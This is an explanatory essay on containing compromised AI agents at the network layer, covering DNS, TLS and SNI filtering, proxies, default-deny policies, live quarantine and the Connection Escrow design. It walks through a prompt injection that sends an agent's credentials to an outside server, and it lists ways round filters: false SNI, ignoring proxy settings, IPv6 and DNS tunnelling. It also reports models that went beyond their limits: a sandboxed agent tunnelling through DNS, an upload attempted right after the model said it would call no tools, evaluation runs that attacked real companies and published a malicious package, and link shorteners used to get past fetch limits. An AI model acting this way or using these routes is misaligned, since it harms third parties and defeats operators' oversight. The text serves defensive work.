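# Containing a compromised AI agent at the network layer without decrypting its traffic

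## What a network operator can see and control when traffic is encrypted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it calls in a loop until it finishes a task. Much of this work crosses a network, as the agent sends prompts to a model, downloads software, reads web pages and posts results. An agent is compromised when its actions no longer serve its operator, whether because of hostile input, hostile code or its own pursuit of a goal. The operator can quarantine a compromised agent by restricting what it can reach or send during an investigation. The network suits this purpose because the operator can control it without the agent's cooperation. However, most internet connections are now encrypted, which hides their content from everyone between the two ends, so the operator must either work with what stays visible or arrange to read the rest.

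Suppose a company asks a coding agent to do a routine library upgrade and open a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. The agent needs to reach three destinations: a model API, which runs its language model; a code host such as GitHub, where it reads and writes code; and a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores software packages so that agents need not contact public registries. It also holds a key for the model API and a token for the code host. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running coding agents inside small virtual machines, treats these connections and credentials as the ways an agent can do harm, because the connection that brings packages in can also carry data out, and an agent that can read a key can send it anywhere.

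The agent reads an issue that a stranger filed on the repository. Part of the issue is worded as instructions to gather the agent's credentials and send them to an outside server, and the agent follows them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text in the same input.

### One outbound connection, step by step

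To reach the outside server, the agent starts with the server's name. Computers route traffic by numeric IP address, so the agent's environment asks a resolver, a Domain Name System (DNS) server, for the matching address. Traditional DNS sends this query as plain text, so anyone on the path can read it. An operator who runs the resolver can log the query or refuse to answer it.

That control has gaps. A program that already knows the numeric address skips the lookup. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues point out in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* that encrypted forms of DNS hide the lookup from the network. A lookup is also an outbound message that can carry information to whoever runs the servers for the name in question. *Tracekit Box* cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent confined to a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by passing its traffic through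 DNS, which the network filter ignored.

Once it has the server's address, the environment opens a TCP connection, the two-way link that most internet services use. Client and server exchange three short packets before any content moves. An observer sees both IP addresses, both port numbers (which distinguish services on the same machine) and the time. A firewall can refuse the connection at this point, before the agent has sent the server any content.

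IP addresses are a poor substitute for domain names, though, because cloud services change addresses often and many unrelated sites can share one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), describes rules based on IP addresses as insufficient for this reason and calls for rules based on domain names.

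TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet connections between a client and a server, and its current standard dates from July 2026. The client opens with a message called the ClientHello, which lists the protocol versions and ciphers it supports and carries its half of a key exchange. The ClientHello usually also includes the Server Name Indication (SNI), which names the server the client wants to reach. A machine that hosts many sites needs that name to choose the right certificate, and a server may reject a client that omits it. The server replies with its half of the key exchange. Rescorla explains in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* that the two sides then share keys and encrypt everything that follows, including the rest of the handshake.

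An operator can filter by name at the ClientHello, where a device on the path can read the SNI, compare it with an allowlist (the list of destinations that a policy permits) and drop the connection if the name isn't listed. The device can allow or block the handshake, but it cannot make the two ends use weaker encryption without their detecting it. The client supplies the name, so a compromised client can supply a false one. Rescorla and colleagues describe SNI as "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted in TLS 1.3", and their extension, published in March 2026, encrypts it. An observer can then still see which hosting provider the client is contacting but can no longer read which of the provider's sites it wants. In a managed environment, the operator can disable the extension by policy if the client software honours the setting.

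After the handshake, the operator can see the size, direction and timing of each encrypted record, and can add up the sizes. Rescorla notes that TLS does not hide the length of the data it carries, although either end may pad its records to obscure it. Sizes and timings can reveal a good deal when there are few possible messages, as with a video server that has a fixed catalogue. The operator can still slow or cut the connection at this stage.

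These visible traces are the connection's metadata, which includes addresses, ports, timing, volume and usually the server's name. In the running example, the metadata exposes the theft rather well because the outside server's name and address appear nowhere in the agent's task. It would expose much less if the injected text told the agent to post the credentials in a public comment on the code host. The address, port and server name would then match those of a legitimate pull request, and a credential is only a few dozen characters long, so it would add little to the traffic volume. Encryption would hide the page requested, whether the agent was reading or writing, and the text itself.

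### Reading the content: TLS termination

TLS is designed to protect traffic even from an attacker who controls the whole network. An operator watching an agent's traffic is in the same position as that attacker, so the operator can read the content only by arrangement with one of the two endpoints.

The arrangement uses a proxy, a server that relays an agent's connections or fetches material on its behalf. Some proxies pass the encrypted bytes along unread. Others perform TLS termination, which means they end the encrypted session, read the content and open a second session to the real server. For this to work, the operator first installs its own certificate authority in the agent's environment, so that programs there trust certificates the operator issues. When the agent tries to reach the code host, the proxy answers with such a certificate, and the client completes its handshake with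 the proxy. Rescorla requires the proxy to behave as a proper server to the agent and as a proper client to the real server, which includes checking the real server's certificate, something the agent can no longer do itself. TLS then protects each of the two connections separately, but its guarantees do not extend to the proxy between them.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy of this kind around its training sandboxes. The proxy inspects each request inside the TLS tunnel, so its rules can match the path and the method (the verb that marks a web request as a read or a write) as well as the host. In the machine-learning environments, the rules allow model downloads but block datasets from the same hosting service, which would be impossible with rules based only on server names.

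An operator may still choose not to decrypt traffic at a proxy. The proxy would hold every password, token and prompt in readable form, which would make it an attractive target for intruders. Some programs accept only a particular certificate and fail when their traffic goes through such a proxy, and privacy rules or contracts may forbid decryption.

### Three threats

A measure that stops one kind of compromise may do nothing against another, and it helps to keep three apart.

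In the running example, an honest agent has met hostile input. The operator chose every program in its environment, and the model is trying to be useful. It works through its ordinary tools with its own credentials, so its requests tend to come from the expected software and respect that software's proxy settings. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) lists related attacks, such as planting false entries in an agent's long-term memory, and adds that agents also disclose sensitive data when no attacker is present. Better training reduces these failures but does not guarantee that they won't happen. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone will make models resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future, and they design for a model that the attacker already controls.

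Hostile code is harder to contain. If a library on the package mirror contains malware, the malware runs when the agent installs or tests it, whether or not the model has been deceived. Such code opens its own connections, so a safeguard that examines only the model's tool calls will miss them. It can also ignore a proxy setting, use an unusual protocol or contact an address directly. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that both of the systems tested let agents execute arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and outbound network connections.

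Little separates these two threats, because a hijacked agent with a command line can write whatever program it needs. So can an agent that pursues a goal of its own, as the DNS case suggests. A cautious operator therefore plans for hostile code even when the only visible reason for suspicion is a strange paragraph in an issue.

Several agents acting together can leak data even if each contacts only destinations on its own allowlist. Suppose one copy of the company's coding agent has access to customer records and another has permission to publish on the public web. The first can leave the records in a shared repository, and the second can read and publish them. The repository is then a shared channel, meaning any place where one agent can leave information that another can read. A rule that checks each agent's connections separately won't detect the leak.

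### Where enforcement has to sit

Measures against these threats work only if the agent cannot alter their enforcement. Tran and colleagues argue this from an old question in network design, whether a function belongs in the network or in the machines at its ends. The usual answer is to put it in the end machines if they can do the job completely. An agent that someone else can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, so enforcement belongs in the network. They borrow a second requirement from Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks, that all traffic must pass through the point that enforces the policy.

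Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code shows how the condition can fail. Claude Code can restrict shell commands to chosen files and network domains. If a user turns off the file restrictions but keeps the network ones, commands that run without approval can rewrite Claude Code's settings file and so widen their access the next time they run. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* guards against a similar failure on Kubernetes by giving the agent no network route to the server through which administrators change the cluster's configuration.

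Tran and colleagues, who propose placing the guard in the network, acknowledge that rules about connections alone can keep an agent from reaching an unapproved destination but cannot keep it from disclosing too much to an approved one. Their proposal therefore adds a component that reads each request and judges whether the disclosure suits the task. They also concede that an attacker might mislead this component through the context the agent supplies. A rule that checks only the destination is cruder, but it does not use that context and so cannot be misled by it.

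A network operator also cannot control what happens on the machine itself. Even with every connection cut, the hijacked coding agent can still delete files, kill processes or weaken a test so that faulty code passes. It can write a note into its own memory that will steer it again after the quarantine ends, or add a flaw to the proposed change for a colleague to merge. Anthropic pairs file isolation with network isolation for this reason. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out the keys it finds on disk, and without file isolation, it could tamper with system resources until it regained network access.

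### How widely agent products filter traffic

Little research has examined this boundary. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists only one paper under network egress control, which is control over the traffic that leaves an agent's environment. The system in that paper has to read messages between agents because it rewrites incoming ones and reduces the detail in outgoing ones.

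The most careful evidence on products comes from Pirch and colleagues, who studied OpenClaw and three similar assistants. These programs run on a user's own machine, connect to the user's files and accounts, and install third-party extensions. The team chose the most popular GitHub project in each of four design families and ran each mostly on recommended default settings. They restored a clean virtual machine before every run and recorded the outcome from the operating system's kernel rather than relying on the agent's own account. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

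| Agent | Design | Network filtering | Fetched an arbitrary web address | Messaged an unauthorised recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Full-featured original | None | Yes | Yes |
| IronClaw | Security-focused rewrite | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Nanobot | Minimal code | None | Yes | Yes |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | Full | No | Yes |

IronClaw did not stop the web request. It keeps an allowlist of web addresses for tools that run in its sandbox, but tools that it calls through an external tool server run outside that sandbox. Pirch and colleagues warn that such partial coverage lets an attacker choose another interface. NemoClaw, whose gateway sits outside the agent's container, stopped the web request but still sent messages to people it should not have contacted. This was probably because the messaging service was a permitted destination, and a filter on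 destinations cannot distinguish between recipients there. Across the whole study, 11 of the 16 attacks succeeded against NemoClaw, most of them targeting memory, logs and other users' data on the machine. An attack in which a malicious extension downloaded and ran further code also succeeded.

The study's sample of four assistants is small, and it excludes coding agents on the ground that their makers control the environment more tightly. The makers' documentation only partly supports this. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Its cloud version lets a setup phase download dependencies, then deletes the secrets configured for the job and starts the agent offline. Under those defaults, an agent that obeyed the text in the running example would have neither the configured secrets nor a way to send them. But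 a user who turns on network access in the local version gives the agent unrestricted outbound access unless they also enable a separate domain filter. For the cloud version, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a domain allowlist and an option to permit only read-only HTTP methods.

GitHub's Copilot agent has a firewall with a recommended allowlist, both on by default. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning on the pull request shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub cautions that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When turned on, it also covers only shell commands, while its web-fetching tool and connections to outside tool servers follow other rules. Anthropic advises anyone who wants all of Claude Code behind one boundary to run the whole program inside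 a container or virtual machine.

When these products filter traffic, they often do so without decrypting it. Claude Code's built-in proxy, as Anthropic documented it in May 2026, allows or blocks connections by hostname and does not terminate TLS. Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, also filters by domain without inspecting content. Both companies warn users that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a route for stolen data, but the coding agent in the running example needs access to such a domain to do its job.

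## Refusing connections

A default-deny policy refuses every connection the operator has not explicitly permitted. For the coding agent upgrading a library, the operator would permit the model API, the code host and the package mirror. The firewall would refuse everything else, including the outside server named in the hostile issue.

The opposite policy permits everything except a list of known bad destinations, and errors in that list are more dangerous. Tensorlake's *Updating egress policies on running sandboxes*, an engineering post from a company that sells isolated environments for agents, considers what happens when a server moves to a new IP address. If the rules permit only the old address, the agent loses access to something it needs and somebody notices, but if they forbid only the old address, traffic to the new one goes through.

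An operator also cannot list in advance the destinations an agent might invent. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a hands-on guide from November 2026, collects cases in which agents running Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models contacted invented addresses at Alibaba's cloud storage service. During a security benchmark, the AI company Cohere caught one of these models trying to upload a test string there, although nobody had asked it to and it had just written that it would call no tools. Cohere saw fewer than one such call in 100,000 and could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet, a safeguard that worked without anyone having to predict the address or explain the model's behaviour.

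To quarantine an agent, the operator shortens its list of permitted destinations. The operator might remove the code host and the package mirror but keep the model API so that investigators can still question the agent. Removing the model API as well stops the agent's loop, because its model runs elsewhere, but any program the agent has already started keeps running.

### Silence or a reset

A firewall can refuse a connection by dropping its opening packet without replying. The client cannot tell this from a lost packet, so it keeps retrying. A Linux machine on default settings gives up after about two minutes, although many programs set a shorter limit. The firewall can instead reply with a reset, a TCP packet that ends a connection, and the client gets a "connection refused" error within milliseconds. With either method, nothing reaches the destination if the firewall acts on the opening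 packet.

A filter that needs the server's name must wait until after the TCP handshake, when the SNI arrives. Letting that handshake through to the real server reveals the connection attempt to the destination and may also deliver the first bytes, as Gopalakrishna (2026) points out in *Connection Escrow*. Tensorlake avoids this with a proxy on the host machine that answers the handshake in the server's place, reads the name and resets a forbidden connection without contacting the server.

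| How the operator refuses | What the agent's software sees | Likely wait | What reaches the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall drops the opening packet | No answer, then a timeout | Up to about two minutes | Nothing |
| Firewall answers the opening packet with a reset | "Connection refused" | Milliseconds | Nothing |
| Filter on the path cuts the connection after reading the name | A connection that opens, then fails | Short after a reset, long after a drop | The handshake and perhaps the first bytes |
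| Local proxy answers, reads the name and resets | A connection that opens, then fails when it sends data | Usually under a second | Nothing |

Whether the network resets a refused connection or silently drops it affects what the agent does next. An honest agent can report a reset to its operator and carry on with other work, but after a silent drop it may keep waiting on a package download and assume the network is faulty. Resets also help hostile code find out quickly which destinations are open.

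A scanner can avoid most of the delay from silently dropped connections by setting a timeout of a second and running hundreds of attempts at once. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets after it failed to reach the one it was meant to attack. With those settings, 9,000 dropped attempts would take less than two minutes, compared with twelve and a half days if they were made one after another at two minutes each. A scanner can also work out the policy by comparing the destinations that answer with those that don't. For an operator's own agents, a reset is therefore usually better, since it makes errors easy to diagnose and reveals little that a hostile program couldn't discover anyway.

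### Ending connections that are already open

A new rule may not affect connections the agent has already opened. Most firewalls use connection tracking, which keeps a table of open connections. They check a connection's first packet against the rules, record the result and use that record to let later packets through. Tensorlake warns that a connection allowed under an old policy therefore stays open when the rules change. Long-lived connections are common because web clients keep connections open for reuse and some services hold one open for a whole session.

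Tensorlake's customers run agents that usually need unrestricted internet access during setup, while they download code and packages, and then need to reach only a few destinations once the work begins. Malware in one of those packages could open a connection during setup and keep using it afterwards. Customers who wanted different rules for the two phases used to save a snapshot of the environment and restore it under the new policy. They can now replace the policy while the environment runs.

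The order of operations matters here. An operator who ends the old connections first gives the agent's software a chance to reconnect before the stricter rules take effect. Tensorlake uses this sequence:

1. It checks the complete new set of rules before it touches the live one, so that a malformed rule cannot leave the environment half protected.
2. It saves the new policy as pending, which gives it a point to recover from if something interrupts the change.
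3. It cancels the connections that its proxy is relaying under the old policy and stops any check still in progress from admitting another.
4. It installs the new rules in a single transaction. The firewall stamps each connection with the number of the policy that admitted it, and from this moment it drops every packet that belongs to an older number.
5. It commits the new policy, and the proxy applies it to every later connection.

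The proxy needs its own step because a relayed connection is two connections, one from the agent to the proxy and another from the proxy to the server. The firewall also has to reject packets from the middle of a connection it no longer has on record. Otherwise it might treat such a packet as the start of a new connection and give it a fresh stamp. Tensorlake drops these packets, since a new TCP connection begins with a distinctive opening packet.

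If a failure leaves any doubt about whether the new rules are in force, Tensorlake terminates the environment, because going back to the old policy could permit the connections the update was meant to close. Termination is safe, but an investigator may lose whatever the agent held in memory.

Operators with simpler firewalls can take the same approach by installing the stricter rules, then deleting the tracking records of connections those rules forbid and resetting both ends. If they only drop the packets, Linux on default settings may keep resending data for about fifteen minutes before it abandons the connection. Neither method recovers data the agent has already sent.

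### Holding each connection for a verdict

The rules described so far apply until somebody changes them. Connection Escrow instead makes a separate decision about each connection. Gopalakrishna, an independent researcher, built it in October 2026. It runs on Kubernetes, where containers run together in small groups called pods.

A program requests a TCP connection from the operating system's kernel by calling a function named connect(). Linux has a facility named eBPF that lets administrators attach small programs to points inside the kernel. Gopalakrishna attaches one to connect() for every process in the agent's pod. It runs before the kernel chooses a route or builds a packet. It records the destination, the process and the socket cookie, a unique number the kernel assigns to the agent's end of the connection. It then replaces the destination with the address of an interceptor, a separate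 program on the same machine. The agent's software connects to the interceptor, and connect() returns success as it would for an ordinary connection.

The interceptor uses the cookie to find the original destination, then works out which pod, process and program file made the request. It identifies the file by a digest, a short code computed from the file's contents, so renaming a program does not disguise it. Before forwarding anything, the interceptor waits up to 150 milliseconds for the agent's software to write its first bytes and, if they form a ClientHello, reads the server's name from it.

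It then passes these details to a verifier, which runs in a separate container and has its own signing key. The verifier applies the operator's rules, which can allow the connection, deny it or hold it for a person to decide. The rules can also limit how often a pod connects. The verifier signs its answer. An approval contains one socket cookie, an expiry time and a code computed from the destination and the first bytes.

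The interceptor checks all of this and marks the approval as used before it opens a connection to the real server and passes on the bytes it was holding. If the verifier refuses, fails or does not respond within 1,000 milliseconds, the interceptor resets the agent's connection and ignores any approval that arrives later.

The approval is this narrow because, if the verifier approved a host in general, a hijacked agent could obtain the approval with a harmless request and then use it for a harmful one. The agent also cannot ask the verifier for approvals itself, because the system holds and refuses its connection to the verifier too.

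Gopalakrishna put the system through 36 adversarial checks, and it passed them all. Each check ran a process in the agent's position and recorded what the destination received. In some checks, the process presented approvals that were forged, expired, replayed or meant for another connection. In others, it tried to connect from a child process or a renamed program. When Gopalakrishna stopped the verifier, even permitted destinations became unreachable, as the design intends. A fallback for machines that cannot load eBPF programs passed the 33 checks that applied to it. The mechanism therefore meets its specification against attacks its designer anticipated, but an intruder looking for new attacks would be a harder test.

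Over 200 connections made one after another on a single machine, the median delay was 4.3 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 6.8. Applying the rules took only 24 microseconds of that, while the exchange with the verifier took about half. With 16 agents sharing the machine's two processors, the median rose to 32 milliseconds. An agent's tool calls often take hundreds of milliseconds or more, so its users would hardly notice the delay.

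Holding a connection for a person to review takes much longer. Nobody can read a request and answer it within the one-second deadline that Gopalakrishna tested. An operator who wants human review has to set a longer deadline, and the agent's program may then wait the full length of it.

Gopalakrishna also tried the system on a Kubernetes cluster. Six pods opened 100 connections each, and the interceptor held and released all 600, with a median delay of 18 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 38. All 600 went to a permitted service, so this run tested performance under load. In a smaller test of refusal, a pod tried three times to reach a forbidden service, once through a child process, and the service received nothing.

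For comparison, Gopalakrishna configured the pod's software to use a proxy that refused everything. An ordinary web request failed, but a program that ignored the proxy setting reached the forbidden service and delivered its data.

The cluster had one machine, or node, and the system is a prototype whose interceptor is a single Python process. Gopalakrishna has not measured the system across several nodes, where each node would need its own interceptor and some requests to the verifier would cross the network.

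### What a hook on connect() misses

The prototype holds TCP connections over IPv4, a still common version of the internet's addressing system, but has no hooks for its successor, IPv6, so IPv6 connections bypass it. An operator would have to disable IPv6 in the pod or block it with a separate firewall rule.

The kernel applies a cruder rule to UDP, which sends packets without first setting up a connection. It permits UDP packets to the cluster's own DNS resolver and refuses all others, without consulting the verifier. This also blocks HTTP/3, the newest version of the web protocol, because it runs over UDP. Most clients can fall back to TCP, where the interceptor holds their connections as usual.

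Name lookups are a more serious gap, because a program normally makes one before it calls connect(). Gopalakrishna acknowledges that Connection Escrow hides the connection attempt from the destination but does not hide the lookup. An agent whose connection is refused may therefore already have sent a few characters out through DNS, so the resolver needs an allowlist too.

The system can also fail to hold a pod's earliest connections. It watches for new pods and attaches its hook to each one, but a pod may open connections before the hook is in place. Gopalakrishna suggests attaching the hook before the pod's first program runs. If an operator attaches the hook to an agent already under suspicion, the agent's existing connections will continue until something else ends them.

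Connections that the interceptor has already released pose a similar problem, because the verifier determines whether a connection may open, and the basic system then relays whatever passes through it. Stricter rules will stop the agent's next connection, but a quarantine must also close the ones released earlier. The operator can find these because they all run through the interceptor.

The hook also responds only to connections that start inside the pod. If an outside machine connects to a program in the pod, that program can send data out in its reply without calling connect(), so the operator needs a separate rule against incoming connections. A service in another pod that fetches web pages for the agent makes its own connections, which don't trigger the agent's hook.

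Finally, the design depends on the security of the machine it runs on, because someone with full administrative control of the node can detach the hook. The fallback for machines without eBPF is also unsafe for an agent with administrative rights inside its container, because it identifies the agent's traffic by the user account that sends it. An ordinary default-deny firewall outside the pod would still catch some of what the hook misses, and Gopalakrishna intends the system to supplement such a firewall.

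### How long a permission should last

A standing allowlist lets every process the policy covers connect to the listed destinations for as long as the policy is loaded. It is fast because the firewall can apply it without consulting anything else, and it keeps working if a verifier fails. Its weakness is that it may include destinations the operator added for a task that ended months ago, which a compromised agent can still use.

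Several tools already ask the user before allowing network access. OpenSnitch, a firewall for Linux, pauses each new connection to ask, and applies a default if the user doesn't answer within 15 seconds. Claude Code's sandbox asks about each new host, but approval covers that host for the rest of the session. In Gopalakrishna's comparison, none of the earlier systems ties an approval to a single socket as Connection Escrow does.

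The benefit depends on the verifier's rules. If its only rule is to allow the code host, it will approve every connection there, just as an allowlist would. The interceptor supplies enough detail for more specific rules, such as allowing the usual version-control program to reach the code host but refusing a program that the agent compiled a minute ago. However, the prototype's rules check the pod's identity, the destination and the form of the request, but not the digest of the program file, so an operator would have to add that check.

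Even with simple rules, the interceptor logs the process, program file, destination and outcome for every decision, and it links the entries so that a later change to any of them is detectable. An investigator could use the log to see whether a legitimate tool or an unfamiliar program tried to reach the outside server.

Tran and colleagues propose permissions that last for one task. In their design, the agent has no network access by default, and each task comes with a narrow set of capabilities, which are permissions that the agent cannot forge and the operator can revoke. Each capability names the destination, the type of data the agent may share and the purpose. The library upgrade might come with one capability for the package mirror and another for the repository that needs the change, and both could expire once the pull request is open.

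Network researchers first developed capabilities to control unwanted traffic. In SIFF, machines must exchange capabilities before they can send privileged traffic, so a receiver can have unwanted traffic blocked before it uses up network capacity. A later scheme, TVA, requires a sender to get the receiver's permission first, and devices along the path discard traffic that lacks it. Copying this directly would not prevent data theft, because the receiver would be the one stealing the data and would give permission. Tran and colleagues instead have a trusted policy authority make the decision.

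A network that leaves traffic encrypted can enforce only part of such a capability. It can check the destination and the expiry time, but not the type of data or the purpose. Tran and colleagues also leave open how finely to divide permissions to protect private information. A capability that is too broad amounts to an allowlist, and one that is too narrow will interrupt the agent whenever its task changes unexpectedly.

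Permissions for a task seem the most practical of the three for routine work, because they expire without anyone having to remove them. Connection Escrow could then check each connection against the current task. But neither would stop a leak through the code host, which must stay reachable for the upgrade.

### Testing that the refusal works

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had run on machines with live internet access, although the instructions told the model it had none. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

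Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In four of those runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so it was available. In the sixth, a model that had scanned 9,000 targets broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

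In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident to the list. It had happened in January 2026, during a run of an early Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic had missed it in the first search by overlooking a set of transcripts from environments that also turned out to have internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse.

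The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An alarm for unexpected outside addresses, had there been one, would have had ample time to go off. Anthropic acknowledges that validating every path to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Watching a model's behaviour is a poor way to find an open connection. The July review found about one harmful run in every 23,500, so an operator could watch thousands of runs, see nothing wrong and conclude that the environment was sealed. A single attempt to reach an outside server before the first run would have exposed the mistake.

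Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In April it had begun a security drive that set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, but the drive missed evaluations, especially those in third-party environments. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default. The environment may connect only to the model's API, the API keys must stay outside it, and the partner should verify the configuration before every evaluation.

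Partners should also have the model try to escape its sandbox before the evaluation starts, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access, which may be false. In the July incidents, that false statement made matters worse because the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

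Smaller setups can fail just as quietly. Mark Bartlett, who wrote the InsiderLLM guide, tried several ways to cut off an agent on Ubuntu Linux, and two that looked right were not. A service manager setting that is supposed to remove a program's network access let everything through when he applied it to a service running under an ordinary user account. A firewall rule aimed at the agent's account also refused the last packets of every other user's connections.

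A good test runs inside the agent's environment, with the agent's account and privileges, and tries to send data. Tensorlake cautions that a successful connect() on its system doesn't prove that the destination was reached, because the proxy accepts the connection first and may refuse it later. The operator should also run the receiving server, to confirm that nothing arrived. The test should try hostnames, numeric addresses, IPv6, UDP and DNS, and include a child process that ignores proxy settings. To test the quarantine, the operator can open a permitted connection, apply the stricter policy and check that the connection ends. The operator should also check that permitted destinations remain reachable, because engineers tend to loosen a policy that keeps breaking their work.

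Reliably refusing connections would not have prevented every recent incident. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests that deliberately gave it access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases, which the company says had minimal impact. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. An operator who filters only by destination and cannot trust the agent with the form has to block the whole site.

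Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported two days later that Anthropic had gone further than refusing single sites and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut applies to all evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents. The cut makes it harder to realistically assess an agent that will work on the web after release.

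## Forcing all traffic through an authorised exit

Egress pinning forces all of an agent's traffic through one authorised exit, which is a gateway or proxy. The agent must have no route to anywhere except this exit, because otherwise any program could bypass it and avoid its policy. The exit must also forward traffic only to permitted destinations, or the operator will have a complete log of the agent's connections without having blocked any of them.

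A simple firewall can enforce the first rule, because it only needs to recognise the exit's address. The exit then does the harder job of telling one web service from another.

### Enforced routes and proxy settings

Operators usually direct software to a proxy through a setting, often an environment variable that holds the proxy's address. Most web clients read this setting, but many database clients don't, and hostile code can ignore it, as described in Gopalakrishna's comparison.

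One way to make the proxy setting mandatory is to block every other way out. Docker's *Network policies* describes sandboxes that block raw TCP and UDP connections, so a program that doesn't use the proxy cannot connect. Alternatively, the operating system can redirect traffic by rewriting the destination of each outgoing connection so that it arrives at the exit, whatever address the program specified. Redirection needs no configuration in the software, so legitimate programs without proxy support keep working.

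GitHub uses both methods for agents that run in GitHub Actions, its service for automated builds and tests. By default, everything in an Actions job shares one trust domain, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that a rogue agent there can read secrets and contact arbitrary hosts. The firewall described in GitHub's *Security Architecture* puts the agent in one container and Squid, a widely used proxy, in another. Rules inside the agent's container redirect its web traffic to Squid, and the container then gives up the privilege it would need to change them. Squid refuses any server whose name is on its blocklist or missing from its allowlist.

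Another set of rules on the host machine, outside both containers, lets Squid connect anywhere but limits the agent to Squid and two approved DNS resolvers. The rules drop everything else, including SSH, the protocol for remote logins.

The host rules matter most because they still hold when another part fails. If the redirection never loads, the host drops the traffic that the agent sends directly to the internet. If Squid crashes, connections time out. If the agent starts another container, that container joins the same network and is subject to the same rules. GitHub identifies one failure that would let traffic escape, in which an attacker with full administrative control of the host deletes the rules. It accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read the secrets, and because every job starts on a fresh machine.

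The host rules let Squid connect anywhere, so its allowlist is the only limit on destinations, and a flaw in Squid would be serious. Users can fill the list with named groups from GitHub's *Network Permissions*, such as the package registries for one programming language. Groups save effort but can permit more than a task needs. For example, the container group covers three public registries.

### Three ways to identify a destination

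An exit that leaves traffic encrypted can identify a destination by its IP address, by the name the agent looked up, or by the SNI.

| Method | Input | Decision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The destination address in the first packet | Permit it if it is on a list of addresses or ranges | Permits every site that shares a listed address, and refuses a permitted service that has moved |
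| Name lookup | The name in the DNS query | Answer only for permitted names, and permit connections only to the addresses in those answers | Permits other sites at the same address |
| SNI | The name in the ClientHello | Permit it if it is on the allowlist | Accepts a false name if the client writes one |

Address rules work with any protocol and need no cooperation from the client. They suit services whose addresses the operator controls, such as the internal package mirror. They can also suit the model API, because the three largest cloud providers offer private connections to their model services. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that with such a connection, the allowlist can hold a private address instead of a public one. Address rules are too coarse for most public services, which share addresses and change them.

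Filtering by name lookup improves on this. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes the strict version, which some companies call zero-trust DNS. The agent's environment sends every lookup to one designated resolver, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic except connections to addresses that resolver has returned. A program cannot use an address it got elsewhere, and a service that changes address stays reachable because the next lookup returns the new one. However, the firewall still grants permission by address, so if the code host shared an address with an unrelated site, looking up the code host would allow connections to both.

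In a typical name-aware policy in Kubernetes, the operator specifies a hostname, and networking software such as Cilium observes the answers to lookups and permits the addresses they contain. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Google's version holds at most 50 addresses for each name, so a service that rotates through more than that could fail intermittently. Microsoft's version is a paid add-on, and the company warns that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second from a single pod. On clusters without name-aware rules, the operator can install Cilium or force traffic through a proxy.

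The SNI is more precise because it distinguishes between sites at the same address. Under TLS 1.2, as Campling and colleagues recount, operators read the server's certificate, which crossed the network unencrypted. They came to rely on the SNI only recently, after TLS 1.3 encrypted the certificate. The SNI is weaker evidence than the certificate in one respect, because a server has to prove that it holds the key for its certificate but a client can write any name in the SNI. Well-designed proxies therefore check the SNI against other signs, such as DNS records and the reputation of the address.

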